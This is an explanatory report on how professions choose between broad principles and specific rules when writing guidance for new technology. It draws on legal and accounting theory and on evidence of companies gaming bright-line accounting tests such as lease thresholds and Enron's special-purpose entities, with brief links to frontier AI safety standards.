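# Principles or specific rules: how professions have written guidance for new technology, and what this means for frontier AI safety standards

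## What separates a principle from a rule, and who writes professional guidance?

Professional guidance consists of the codes, standards and opinions that set out how lawyers, doctors, accountants, engineers and other experts should do their jobs. Its writers can state a broad duty, such as "be competent in the tools you use", and trust practitioners to apply it, or they can issue a specific command, such as "examine the patient in person first". The choice is hardest when a technology is new, because nobody yet knows how people will use it. Older professions have faced this choice many times, and legislators and standards bodies now face it in writing safety requirements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level.

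A principle is a requirement that states an aim or a quality and leaves its application to judgement. A rule is a requirement whose authors fix its content before anyone acts, so applying it takes little judgement. Legal theorists often call a principle a "standard", but from here on this report uses that word only as accountants and engineers do, for a whole published document of requirements, which may contain both principles and rules.

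### One duty at four levels

When a lawyer starts to keep client files on a new kind of device or send them through a new online service, American texts deal with this at four levels of specificity.

The most general example is the duty of competence in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' association, drafts for the states to adopt. A comment to Model Rule 1.1 asks lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. It does not mention client files, so the lawyer has to notice that a new tool raises a question of confidentiality, find out how the tool handles data, and decide what to do.

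Model Rule 1.6(c) is narrower. *Cybersecurity and the rules of professional conduct*, a column in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, explains that the rule obliges lawyers to guard against outsiders gaining access to confidential information, whether by accident or by design. The rule makes this aim explicit but leaves the means open by requiring "reasonable efforts", so a sole practitioner who drafts wills and a large firm that handles mergers may reasonably take different precautions.

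A state regulation, the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *Standards for the Protection of Personal Information of Residents of the Commonwealth*, is more specific still. It requires businesses to encrypt personal information stored on laptops and other portable devices or sent across public networks. It doesn't prescribe a method, and it counts data as encrypted if nobody can assign meaning to them without a confidential process or key. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding 201 CMR 17.00* adds that lawyers must comply too, and that a laptop password is not enough because it leaves the data unaltered. Some judgement remains, because the duty applies only where encryption is "technically feasible". The regulation also covers less than Rule 1.6(c), which protects a client's confession or merger plan. Both can fall outside the regulation because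 it defines "personal information" as a name combined with a Social Security, driver's licence or financial account number.

A Massachusetts statute on data breaches is at the specific end of the range between principles and rules. Its definition of "encrypted", as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, requires "a 128-bit or higher algorithmic process". A lawyer can check that against a product's specification sheet. A rule like this, which depends on a number or a yes-or-no fact, is called a bright line.

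The statute allowed the state's consumer office to define encryption further. In August 2009, the office replaced a definition that had required an algorithmic process, or an alternative at least as secure, with a more technology-neutral one, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter's *Massachusetts Data Security Rules Amended Again* (2009). The office said it made the change so that the regulation would not impede the adoption of new encryption methods.

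### Detail and timing

Debates about principles and rules often confuse two properties of a text: how much detail it has, and whether its content is decided before people act or only afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow treated these as separate questions in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses water pollution as an example. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A principle bans the release of "hazardous" substances, and a court decides after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

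Both rules and principles can be crude or fine-grained. A rule may list three entries or three thousand, and a court applying a principle may weigh one factor or thirty. Kaplow argues that courts don't have time to consider everything, although commentators often assume that their freedom to do so makes judgement after the fact subtler. Nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a negligence case with modest stakes, while tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked the open question.

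Timing is a matter of degree, and the wording of a text is a poor guide to it. A ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list, with no change in its wording, if everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is. Professional bodies produce this effect deliberately with interpretive guidance, which consists of opinions, examples and answers that settle how an existing text applies without changing it. The ABA's ethics committee has done this for "reasonable efforts". According to its *Formal Opinion 483*, an earlier opinion, 477R, explained what the phrase requires of lawyers who send client information over the internet. Anyone who compares a "principle" with a "rule" therefore has to look at the surrounding opinions and known enforcement habits as well as the text.

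### Misfit and safe harbours

Misfit is the gap between what a text covers and what its purpose requires. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver uses the example of a 1959 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial flights. The rule was meant to stop unsafe pilots from flying. It was over-inclusive because it also grounded healthy pilots of 61, who fell outside that purpose. On its own, it was also under-inclusive, since it let a 55-year-old pilot with failing eyesight keep flying.

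Diver wrote out two alternatives to the age limit. The first bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". This seems to match the purpose exactly, but readers will disagree about what it means. The second is a set of tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit does not solve the problem either. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" brings the vagueness back, and an exemption for anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes tests the wrong thing.

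The FAA knew that its age limit for pilots was over-inclusive. According to a 1983 statement by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the FAA noted that no test could yet measure an individual pilot's fitness well enough, and it apparently judged that grounding some fit pilots was better than risking crashes. (Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007.) ACUS also pointed out that a vague text that matches its purpose on paper can still fail in practice if the people applying it misread it. Principles therefore move the mismatch between text and purpose from drafting to application, where it is harder to see.

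Drafters can combine principles and rules with a safe harbour, a specified way of acting that the authority accepts as compliance with a broader duty. US securities law restricts the resale of unregistered securities by an "underwriter", and sellers were long unsure whether the term covered them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, used to answer their enquiries one at a time. It then published five objective criteria and accepted any seller who met them as compliant. A seller who did not meet them could still argue for an exemption, but carried a heavy burden of proof. A safe harbour can also be too strict. ACUS judged the original version of this one restrictive enough to discourage companies from raising capital.

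Similarly, US health data law requires notification of a breach only if the health information was "unsecured". The US health department's *Guidance to Render Unsecured Protected Health Information Unusable, Unreadable, or Indecipherable* lists encryption as a way to secure data, provided that nobody has compromised the key. A hospital that encrypts its laptops therefore knows in advance that it may not have to write to every patient if it loses one.

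### Three types of accounting standard

Accounting has the most developed vocabulary for these differences. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, Congress ordered a study of whether the United States should move to "principles-based" accounting. The SEC staff delivered it in 2003. They found the usual two labels too loose to be useful and described three types of standard instead:

- Rules-based standards have bright lines, many exceptions and long guidance. The US standard on derivatives listed nine exceptions to its own scope. Those exceptions alone had produced 15 further items of official interpretation, and the guidance on derivatives ran to more than 800 pages in all.
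- Principles-only standards state an aim and offer little help in applying it. Companies once had to record a loss when a long-lived asset, such as a factory, was "impaired", with no guidance on how to tell.
- Objectives-oriented standards state their objective, give enough guidance to apply it, and have few exceptions and no bright lines. The staff thought that two recent US standards, on mergers and on intangible assets, came close.

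The staff found that US accounting standards included examples near all three types. Many international standards were rules-based on close reading, and others were so general that they were principles-only. The staff therefore rejected the view, held by many commentators at the time, that American accounting was rules-based and international accounting was principles-based. For the same reason, comparing the two is a weak test of rules against principles.

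The staff also denied that rules remove judgement. An accountant applying a rules-based standard still uses plenty of judgement, but to decide which exception applies rather than what the transaction amounts to economically. The staff's sharpest complaint was that bright-line tests, notably those for leases and mergers, show "financial engineers" how to evade the rules.

The staff's case for the objectives-oriented type is weaker than their case against the other two. They defined it as the optimum, with an "appropriate" amount of guidance, so it is superior partly by definition, and a drafter still has to work out how much guidance is appropriate. They conceded that nobody could test the proposal directly before adopting it.

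### Who writes the guidance, and when it binds

The ABA is a private association, and its Model Rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, usually through its highest court, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did with Rule 1.6(c). Adoption is uneven. The State Bar of Michigan's *Safeguarding Client Data* counted 38 states that had adopted the ABA's comment on technology by December 2019, some with altered wording. The ABA's formal opinions are advisory, and a state's own rules and opinions prevail over them.

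Clients can also set rules by contract. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2017), which represents companies' in-house lawyers, published model security requirements for the outside firms they hire, covering encryption, breach reporting and background checks on staff. A firm whose client includes these in its contract must follow detailed rules, even on matters the state's ethics code leaves open.

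State boards license and discipline doctors under state statutes. The Federation of State Medical Boards, their national association, publishes model policies that take effect only where a board or legislature adopts them. A licensing board that relies on an open-ended duty can lose in court. Diver cites a 1980 case in which Oregon's dental board had no grounds to revoke a licence for "unprofessional conduct", because the statute did not define the term and no rule forbade what the dentist had done.

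Accounting standards bind more firmly. The SEC has legal authority over the accounts of companies that file with it, but since 1973 it has relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to write the standards. The SEC presumes that accounts which depart from these standards are misleading. It can overturn a FASB standard by passing a rule, but has rarely done so. The International Accounting Standards Board writes the international equivalents, which become law where a jurisdiction adopts them, as the European Union has.

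Engineering societies publish technical codes, which have no legal force until a statute, regulation or contract adopts them. Many US states, for example, have written the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels into law.

### Compliance, gaming and lag

Two of the three outcomes used to compare these fields are compliance, which is whether people do what the text requires, and gaming, which is meeting the words of a requirement while defeating its purpose. They should be measured separately, because a company that games a bright-line rule perfectly will also show perfect compliance with it. Simple texts can be gamed as well as detailed ones. Kaplow notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands, and that a more complex law may sometimes discourage them.

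Lag is the time between a technology's wide use and guidance that fits it. It should be measured separately for the first guidance, the first binding text and later revisions, because these can be years apart. Massachusetts first issued its data security regulation in September 2008, then amended it twice and repeatedly postponed its start, to March 2010. The regulation requires encryption where "technically feasible", so it came to cover phones without any amendment as phone encryption improved. The state's official answers about the regulation became outdated. They describe phones, "blackberries" and "net books" as devices for which hardly any accepted encryption exists. The state was still publishing them under the letterhead of Charlie Baker, who became governor in 2015, by which time Apple was encrypting iPhones by default.

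Professions also differ in enforcement, in incentives and in how fast their technology changes, so differences in these outcomes don't directly show whether principles or rules work better. In one of ACUS's cases, the age limit for pilots applied to a small and visible group, and the airlines helped to enforce it, so ACUS thought that compliance hardly depended on the rule's precision. In another, the regulations on transporting hazardous materials were also extremely detailed, yet violators ran little risk of detection, and officials attributed many violations to careless or ignorant junior staff. Accountants have a further difficulty because the companies they audit also pay them.

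Reforms often change both the wording of standards and how they are enforced. The law that commissioned the SEC staff's study also created an inspector of auditors, required executives to certify their companies' accounts and raised penalties. The staff wrote that objectives-oriented standards would bring smaller benefits and higher costs without those measures.

Authorities also choose the form of a text to suit their circumstances. The US Social Security Administration had 1.2 million disability applicants in 1980, and state agencies made the initial decisions. It wrote increasingly precise criteria to keep those decisions consistent. The federal office that charters national banks handled its few applications centrally and kept its criteria vague. A simple comparison of results under the two texts would reflect differences in the programmes' size and centralisation as well as in the precision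 of their criteria.

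## What does theory predict when the technology keeps changing?

Economic theories of legal drafting mostly treat the choice between a rule and a principle as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when. Kaplow set out the best-known version in 1992. A rule usually takes more work to write than a principle, because drafters have to settle its content in advance. But a principle takes more work to use, because everyone who tries to follow it, and every court or official who enforces it, has to decide what it requires in the case at hand.

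Whether a rule or a standard takes less work then depends on the number of cases. Korobkin (2000) explains this with speed limits in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*. Lawmakers who set a numerical limit must consider dry roads, bad weather and a range of speeds in advance. A court applying a "reasonable speed" test considers only the conditions on one road on one day, but the next court has to do the same work again. A rule therefore saves work when similar facts keep coming up, because lawmakers do once an analysis that courts would otherwise repeat thousands of times. If cases are rare and varied, most of the situations a detailed rule covers never arise, and the work of writing it is wasted.

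Court cases are only part of the cost of a rule or principle, because people also need to know the law before they act. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner distinguishes three possibilities in Kaplow's model. If nobody takes legal advice, lawmakers need only compare the cost of writing the rule with the cost of the expected court cases. If everyone takes advice, lawmakers must also count the advisers' fees, which are usually higher under a principle. If people will look up a rule but won't pay someone to predict how a court will apply a principle, the rule also leads them to take better precautions, so it may be worth writing even if few disputes reach court.

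Some principles cost less to follow than others. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows "reasonable" disposal, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law instead allows whatever is customary in the trade, finding out what other firms do may cost less than learning a complicated rule. But a new technology has no settled trade practice, so a principle that relies on one isn't available at first.

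### How long a rule has to last

A break-even condition captures the cost side of Kaplow's argument. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a principle, n the number of decisions a year, s the cost of each decision under the principle, r its cost under the rule, and T the rule's useful life in years. Over that time the rule costs F + nrT and the principle costs nsT. The rule is cheaper if F + nrT < nsT, which rearranges to:

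F < n × (s − r) × T

Suppose, for illustration, that a professional body spends $2 million writing a rule, that practitioners make 1,000 decisions a year under it, and that each decision costs $500 less than it would under a principle. The rule saves $500,000 a year and breaks even after four years. If the technology changes enough to make the rule useless after three years, a principle would have been better. At 10,000 decisions a year, the rule breaks even in about five months, and at 100 it takes 40 years.

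F includes more than the cost of drafting. Munger (2026) argues that any change in the law also brings switching costs, habit costs and resistance costs, which fall on the people who have to adapt. If these added another $1 million in the example, the rule would have to last six years. These costs recur each time a body rewrites its rules to follow a technology.

The saving of s − r may also shrink as rulings and opinions settle what a principle requires. In Korobkin's example, once a binding decision establishes that a flat without heating is not "habitable", nobody has to argue the point again. This gives drafters a reason to start with a principle and wait to see which questions recur before writing rules for them.

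The break-even life also depends on how well the rule fits the cases it covers. If the rule's mistakes cost $250 more per decision than the mistakes people make under the principle, the net saving halves and the break-even life doubles to eight years. If they cost $500 more, the rule never pays for itself. The comparison has to include mistakes on both sides because people also misapply principles.

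With a changing technology, misfit also grows. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that gets cheaper. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it may be right one year and wrong the next, while a duty to fit any device worth its cost is right in both. Suppose that the rule in the numerical example fits perfectly at first, and that the harm from misfit then grows by h dollars per decision each year. The rule's total gain after T years is:

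n(s − r)T − ½nhT² − F

If h is $50, the rule breaks even after about five and a half years instead of four. After ten years, the yearly harm from misfit exceeds the yearly saving, so the body should have replaced the rule by then, and its total gain is at best $500,000. If h is more than $62.50, the rule never recovers its cost. That limit equals n(s − r)² / 2F. It doubles if the number of decisions doubles or the cost of writing halves, so a widely used rule can be worth having despite a good deal of technological change.

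### Frequent use against fast change

Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, reach a similar result. In their model, lawmakers add detail to a law until the last piece costs as much to write as it is worth. In simplified notation, they stop where n(v + c) = f, where n is the number of times the law is used, v is the value the extra detail adds each time, c is what it saves on each decision, and f is the cost of writing it. Faster change lowers v because the detail goes out of date sooner, so lawmakers in the model write less specific laws.

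More frequent use therefore favours more detail, and faster change favours less. When both increase together, as they usually do when a new technology spreads while it is still changing, the model does not predict in general whether more or less detail is better. The theory supports the common advice to prefer principles for anything new only if the technology changes fast enough to outweigh the number of people who need an answer.

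In Fon and Parisi's model, law should contain less detail when it is hard to amend and more when specialised courts apply it. Greater complexity has no clear effect on how much detail is best, because it makes rules harder to write but also makes cases harder to decide without them.

Fon and Parisi compared these predictions with the number of articles in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the law of compensation for harm. They think it had so few on torts because the industrial revolution kept producing new kinds of accident. The German code of 1900 had 30 provisions on torts, and a 2004 draft of a European code had 62. On property, the French code had 194 articles, the Italian code of 1865 had 278 and the German code had 442. They attribute this increase to the gradual settling of property law after feudalism.

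The pattern fits, but this is a weak test, and Fon and Parisi themselves call the evidence anecdotal. The number of articles is a rough measure of detail, and they explain each count with a different piece of history. They say France treated property briefly because the law was in flux, but their conclusion lists nineteenth-century property law among the stable areas.

Some writers would leave new technologies mostly to old and very general law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that long-standing principles of tort, contract, due process and criminal law can govern today's technology as they did earlier technology. That would avoid most of F, but each user would still pay to find out what the general law requires. Tort law also has a gap where the possible harm is very large, because a firm that causes a massive loss may have too little money to pay for it. *Rules and Standards When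 Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) makes this point about banks.

Posner doubts that lawmakers can use Kaplow's model at all. They would need to know how many accidents to expect with and without legal advice, how much harm each would do and what the advice costs. Anyone who knew all this would know enough to write the rule. If lawmakers have to commission studies to find out, they must first decide whether the studies are worth their cost, which might take another study, and so on. In practice, Posner says, legislatures mostly imitate earlier law. His objection is strong against anyone who claims to calculate the best form for a text. It is weaker against the model's predictions about the direction of each effect, since a drafter can often tell that a question will come up daily without knowing what each answer costs.

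### Clarity, ease of application and fit

The break-even condition expresses everything in money. Diver instead separates three qualities of a text, because improving one often makes another worse. Transparency, or clarity, means that readers agree on what the words mean. Accessibility is how easily people can apply the text to a real situation, and congruence is how well it fits its purpose. A ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly clear but serve no purpose, while "Immorality is prohibited" might fit a moral purpose exactly but would give nobody fair warning.

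Diver suggested an experiment to measure all three. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the intended readers. Agreement among the readers would measure clarity, the time they took would measure ease of application, and agreement with the answers the drafters wanted would measure fit. He thought these measures would be expensive and imperfect, but they show how a rule can fail without anyone noticing. When a technology changes, an old rule normally stays as clear and easy to apply as before, and only its fit gets worse. People can therefore keep complying with a rule that no longer gives the answers its drafters wanted.

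The most important quality varies with the task. Diver expects clear rules where violations are easy to hide, as in the transport of dangerous chemicals, and where an agency has a heavy caseload. Among four federal agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the clearest penalty scale. He expects more flexible or more intricate rules where a wrong classification does great harm.

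He also expects bodies with many members to use vague wording, because people who disagree about details can often agree on a general phrase. Committees write much professional guidance, so a broad duty on a new technology may reflect disagreement among members rather than a judgement about how fast the technology will change.

### What firms know and regulators don't

In Kaplow's model, a regulator who spends enough on research can find out what compliance costs. Kotowski and colleagues consider what happens if only the regulated firms know this cost. Their main example is a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital. Extra capital makes the whole banking system safer, but its cost differs from bank to bank.

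Under a rule, the regulator has to guess these costs and set the requirement before the banks act. Under a principle, such as a duty to take "due care", the banks choose their capital first. The regulator then learns something about their costs from their choices and sets a requirement for all of them. But banks may guess wrong, so that some hold more capital than they needed to and others have to adjust later at extra expense. Principles therefore look better when the regulator is very uncertain about costs and adjustment is cheap.

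This works best with many small banks, since none of them can influence the outcome alone. A single large bank can exploit the regulator's flexibility. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that holding more capital would give the public $10 million worth of safety, and that it would cost the bank $6 million at the outset but $11 million if done later. The bank holds little capital and waits. By the time the regulator looks, a correction would cost more than it is worth, so the regulator doesn't require one. A rule announced in advance would have produced a net gain of $4 million.

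The rule does better here only because Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator would enforce it even against a bank that ignored it, although the regulator would have the same reason to give way. They justify this assumption by arguing that an agency may be harmed if it fails to enforce rules it has announced, which is plausible for only some agencies. They expect most industries to fall between the two cases, but frontier AI has few large developers and so is closer to the single-bank case.

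### How people wear rules down

In the break-even condition, T depends on how hard people work to get round the rule, as well as on the technology. The economist Paul Romer's *Process, Responsibility, and Myron's Law* takes its title from a remark by the financial economist Myron Scholes: "Asymptotically, any finite tax code collects zero revenue." Given enough time, taxpayers find ways round any fixed set of rules. They rename things to move them into another legal category, or win court rulings that narrow the rules. The more money a rule puts at stake, the harder they try and the shorter its useful life.

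Romer adds two other causes of decay, new technology and growth in the number of users. Email began among a few dozen academics who could rely on reputation, so its designers built in no sure way to check who had sent a message. This became a serious weakness once email had billions of users, and it was also harder to fix because so many users and suppliers had to change together. Engineers began work on better security protocols in 1992 and finished the basic specifications in 1998, but adoption remained slow.

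Narrow fixes may not help much. Traders who engage in "quote stuffing" submit and withdraw huge numbers of price quotes within milliseconds, which can slow a market's computers. One proposal would have made traders leave each quote in place for 50 milliseconds. Romer thought this was probably too narrow, because traders could cause congestion in many other ways.

Official procedure can make revision slower still. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed new heights for stair rails on building sites around 1990 and was asking for comments again in 2005. In the meantime, it told inspectors not to penalise firms whose rails met the proposed rule but broke the one in force. Safety officers who wrote to ask about apparent contradictions waited four to six months for a reply.

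Romer proposes giving named officials responsibility for results, and he thinks this matters more than choosing between principles and rules. His model is the FAA's approval of new aircraft. The manufacturer must convince the agency's examiners that a design is airworthy. No fixed procedure guarantees approval, and the FAA can withdraw it later if new evidence appears.

His evidence for this is thin. He notes that flying is much safer than working on a building site, but the two activities differ in many ways besides their regulators. The FAA also used a fixed age limit for pilots. Kaplow's argument explains quite well why one agency would use a fixed rule for pilots and discretion for aircraft designs, since there are thousands of pilots and few new designs. Discretion also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had delegated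 much of the certification work to Boeing.

### Can principles be more certain than rules?

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite challenged the assumption, made by most of these theories, that rules give more certainty and principles more flexibility. He accepted that rules are more certain when the regulated activity is simple and stable and involves no great economic interests, but argued that principles can be more certain when it is complex, changing and lucrative. In those areas, each loophole leads to a new rule, and each new rule creates more boundaries to exploit. Eventually a well-advised firm can choose among overlapping provisions, and nobody can be sure which one will prevail. Braithwaite preferred binding principles supported by non-binding rules, so that a firm that defeated a principle could not defend itself by showing that it had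 followed the letter of a rule.

Korobkin supports part of this, since he also says that a rule with enough unpredictable exceptions ends up working like a principle. But a principle is certain only if people already agree on what it means. Braithwaite relied on continuing discussion between regulators and firms to produce that agreement, and with a new technology that discussion may have barely begun.

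The legal scholar Julia Black described several such difficulties as paradoxes of principles-based regulation. A broadly worded principle can have a precise meaning, but only among people who share an understanding of it. Principles let firms choose how to comply, yet nervous firms may all copy the same cautious practice. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but if regulators punish too many honest misreadings, firms will demand detailed rules. Principles-based regulation works best where regulators and firms already trust each other, although its supporters often recommend it as a way to build trust.

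### When rules restrain manipulation better

Two formal models from accounting show more exactly how enforcement affects the choice between principles and rules. Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue built one with a company, an auditor, investors and a standard-setter. According to Chicago Booth Review's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (2016), the company's managers can tamper with the evidence they show the auditor, or make side payments to influence the auditor's decision. Rules that depend on hard evidence encourage tampering, while principles that depend on the auditor's judgement encourage managers to put pressure on the auditor.

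The best standard in the model combines a rule with the auditor's judgement. If the evidence falls below a threshold, the rule blocks a favourable report whatever the auditor thinks. Above the threshold, the auditor decides. The standard should leave more to judgement if auditors are hard to corrupt and tampering is costly.

Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, study a company seeking investors for a project that costs 1. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds, so it is worth funding if its chance of success is at least one half. A safer project pays 1.5, so its chance must be at least two thirds. A rule sets the same threshold for both types. A principle, such as "report favourably if the project should earn back its cost", leads to the right threshold for each, but inspectors then have to find out which type each project is, so they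 can check fewer companies on a fixed budget.

The result depends on the penalty for misreporting:

- If penalties are low, the principle is unenforceable. The regulator has to set the strictest possible threshold for every project, so the principle works like a rule that costs more to police.
- If they are somewhat higher, the principle becomes enforceable, but the rule may still be better because more frequent inspections deter more misreporting.
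- If they are high, the principle is better because companies apply the right threshold to each type of project.

Even then, the principle's advantage can be small. If the two types are equally common, the best single threshold under Schantl and Wagenhofer's formulas is about 0.58. That rule blocks some good risky projects and lets through some bad safe ones, yet it achieves about 97% of the gain from a perfectly enforced principle. The difference would be larger if the projects had less in common. Very high penalties can also do more harm than moderate ones if inspectors sometimes misread the facts, because companies that complied may be punished too.

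### Predictions for the professions

The record of the professions can test several predictions that follow from these theories:

- Specific rules about a technology should need revision sooner than principles on the same subject, and the difference should be greatest where the technology changes fastest.
- Where similar questions keep arising, opinions and examples should accumulate around a principle until it works much like a set of rules, even if nobody changes its wording.
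- Where a bright line is worth a lot of money and firms can cheaply redesign their transactions, many transactions should fall just on the favourable side of it.
- Replacing rules with principles should reduce manipulation where inspectors are capable and penalties are substantial, and should do little good, or some harm, elsewhere.
- If Braithwaite is right, people who apply a principle in a complex field should agree with one another at least as often as people who apply detailed rules, provided that they have discussed what the principle means.
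- Where a few large firms dominate and later corrections are expensive, the working meaning of a principle should move towards what those firms have already built.
- If Posner is right about imitation, professions should mostly write guidance on new technology in the same form as their older texts, however often the questions arise and however fast the technology changes.

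## How did companies get around bright lines in accounting?

Accounting is the best test of the prediction that transactions will cluster on the favourable side of a bright line when being on that side is valuable. Listed companies publish audited figures every year, their contracts state amounts and dates, and auditors see both failed and successful attempts to get around the rules. When a standard changes, researchers can compare the same companies before and after. Most of this evidence is about financial contracts such as leases and mergers, not technology, so it shows more about how companies game rules than about how rules lag behind technology.

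### The lease tests of 1976

A company that needs a machine can borrow money to buy it, or it can lease it. A long lease may differ little economically from a loan, but the US lease standard of 1976 required companies to report debt for only some leases. A "capital" lease went on the balance sheet, with the promised rent as a liability, while an "operating" lease stayed off it and the company recorded the rent as an expense each year. Managers often preferred operating leases because lower reported debt makes a company look safer and helps it stay within the limits in its loan agreements.

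A lease was a capital lease if it met any one of four tests. Two of the tests covered leases that would make the company the owner of the asset or let it buy the asset at a bargain price. The other two were bright lines. A lease met one if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's expected life, and the other if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

Suppose that a machine costs $1,000,000 and should last eight years. A company leases it for five years, or 62.5% of its life, so the lease does not meet the 75% test. The 90% test depends on present value, which is what future payments are worth today once interest is taken into account. If the company pays at the end of each year and the discount rate is 8%, each dollar of yearly rent has a present value of:

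1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴ + 1/1.08⁵ ≈ $3.993

If the rent is $225,000 a year, the payments are worth about $898,000 today, which is less than 90% of the machine's value, so the company can keep the debt off its balance sheet. Raising the rent by $1,000 a year brings the payments to about $902,000, which is over the 90% threshold, and the company must report the full amount as debt.

The company might not have to change the rent. If it could justify a discount rate of 8.2%, the payments of $226,000 would be worth about $898,000, and it would again avoid recording the debt. A precise threshold constrains companies less when the figure compared with it depends on estimates. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional tax preparers worked under a stricter or a looser standard. Those under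 the stricter standard interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive as those of the other group.

The lease tests also led to much more guidance. By 2003, the SEC staff had counted 16 FASB statements and interpretations on leases, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 items from the board's Emerging Issues Task Force. The staff described much the same cycle of loopholes and new rules that Braithwaite expected in complex and lucrative fields.

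Leaving percentages out of a standard did not necessarily stop accountants from using them. The old international lease standard, IAS 17, classified leases by who bore the risks and rewards of ownership. But according to Kunkel (2020), in *Ambiguities in Accounting and their Impact on Regulatory Arbitrage*, accountants applied it with the American percentage tests in mind.

### Mergers and special-purpose entities

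American merger accounting also switched abruptly between two methods. A company that took over another could sometimes use "pooling of interests", which added together the values already in the two companies' books. Otherwise it had to use the purchase method and record the acquired business at the price it had paid.

The SEC staff gave an example in which Company A buys Company B with shares worth $1,000. B's books show net assets of $400, and B earns $300 in the following year. Under pooling, A reports the full $300. Under the purchase method, A has the same cash flows but reports only $200, because it must spread the extra $600 it paid for B over six years, as an expense of $100 a year.

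A merger had to meet 12 criteria to qualify for pooling, and almost all of them were bright lines. A company had to exchange its shares for at least 90% of the other company, so a deal for 89% did not qualify. Issuing a single restricted share to an employee at the wrong time could also disqualify a merger. Two deals with the same structure could receive different treatment if one of the companies had recently been a subsidiary. Companies often thought the higher reported profits were worth the expense of meeting the criteria. The FASB abolished pooling in 2001, which ended the gaming of the criteria because companies no longer had a choice of method.

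Special-purpose entities are separate companies or partnerships that a business sets up for a narrow task, such as holding a group of assets. Under the convention of the 1990s, a business could leave such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if independent investors controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Staff at the US securities regulator had described 3% as a minimum that might be too low in some cases, but many accountants treated it as enough.

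The energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001, made this convention notorious. Enron sometimes broke the rule outright. From 1997, it left a partnership called Chewco off its books. Chewco failed the 3% test because part of its supposed outside equity was backed by cash from another Enron partnership and so was not really at risk. Enron admitted in November 2001 that it should have included Chewco in its accounts.

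Other Enron vehicles, known as the Raptors, had the required 3% on paper. The money came from a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, and the vehicles relied heavily on Enron shares to pay what they owed Enron. An inquiry by Enron's board found that many of the company's most significant deals seemed designed to make its accounts look better rather than to transfer risk. Enron also recorded promises to pay for its own shares as equity, which broke ordinary accounting rules. Its collapse is mixed evidence about bright lines because the company gamed some rules and plainly broke others, and a principle would also have forbidden those violations.

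At the time, critics of detailed rules drew a simpler lesson, that such rules encourage companies to follow the letter of the law. IAS Plus' *Principles versus rules* (2002), an article on an accounting news site, linked the affair to this problem, though it noted that the facts had not all come out. It correctly predicted that the United States would change its rules on special-purpose entities. In 2003, the FASB told companies to look at who would bear an entity's losses or receive its gains. It still set a numerical threshold, presuming that equity below 10% was too little, but exceeding the threshold was not automatically enough.

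### Which attempts auditors let pass

Famous cases don't show how often companies try to get round accounting standards, or how often auditors stop them. For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions when they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, meaning to push reported profit towards a figure it wanted. They also said whether they had made the client adjust its accounts.

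The researchers classed a standard as precise if it had a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment in question. They called an attempt "structured" if the client had changed a real contract or transaction, or its timing, and "unstructured" if the client had only leaned on a judgement or estimate. Changing a lease to bring its payments below 90% of the asset's value would be a structured attempt under a precise standard. Nelson gives the results for each combination:

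| Standard | Type of attempt | Attempts | Auditor required a change | Auditor let it pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Structured | 46 | 7 (15%) | 39 |
| Precise | Unstructured | 156 | 97 (62%) | 59 |
| Imprecise | Structured | 21 | 7 (33%) | 14 |
| Imprecise | Unstructured | 292 | 115 (39%) | 177 |

Clients structured 23% of their attempts under precise standards but only 7% of those under imprecise ones, which supports the prediction that bright lines encourage people to redesign transactions. A client has good reason to pay for a redesign if it can be sure that the auditor will accept the result. Auditors usually did accept it and were reluctant to argue that a deal's substance mattered more than its form. Nelson reports that this was true even when the standard warned that its criteria did not fit every case.

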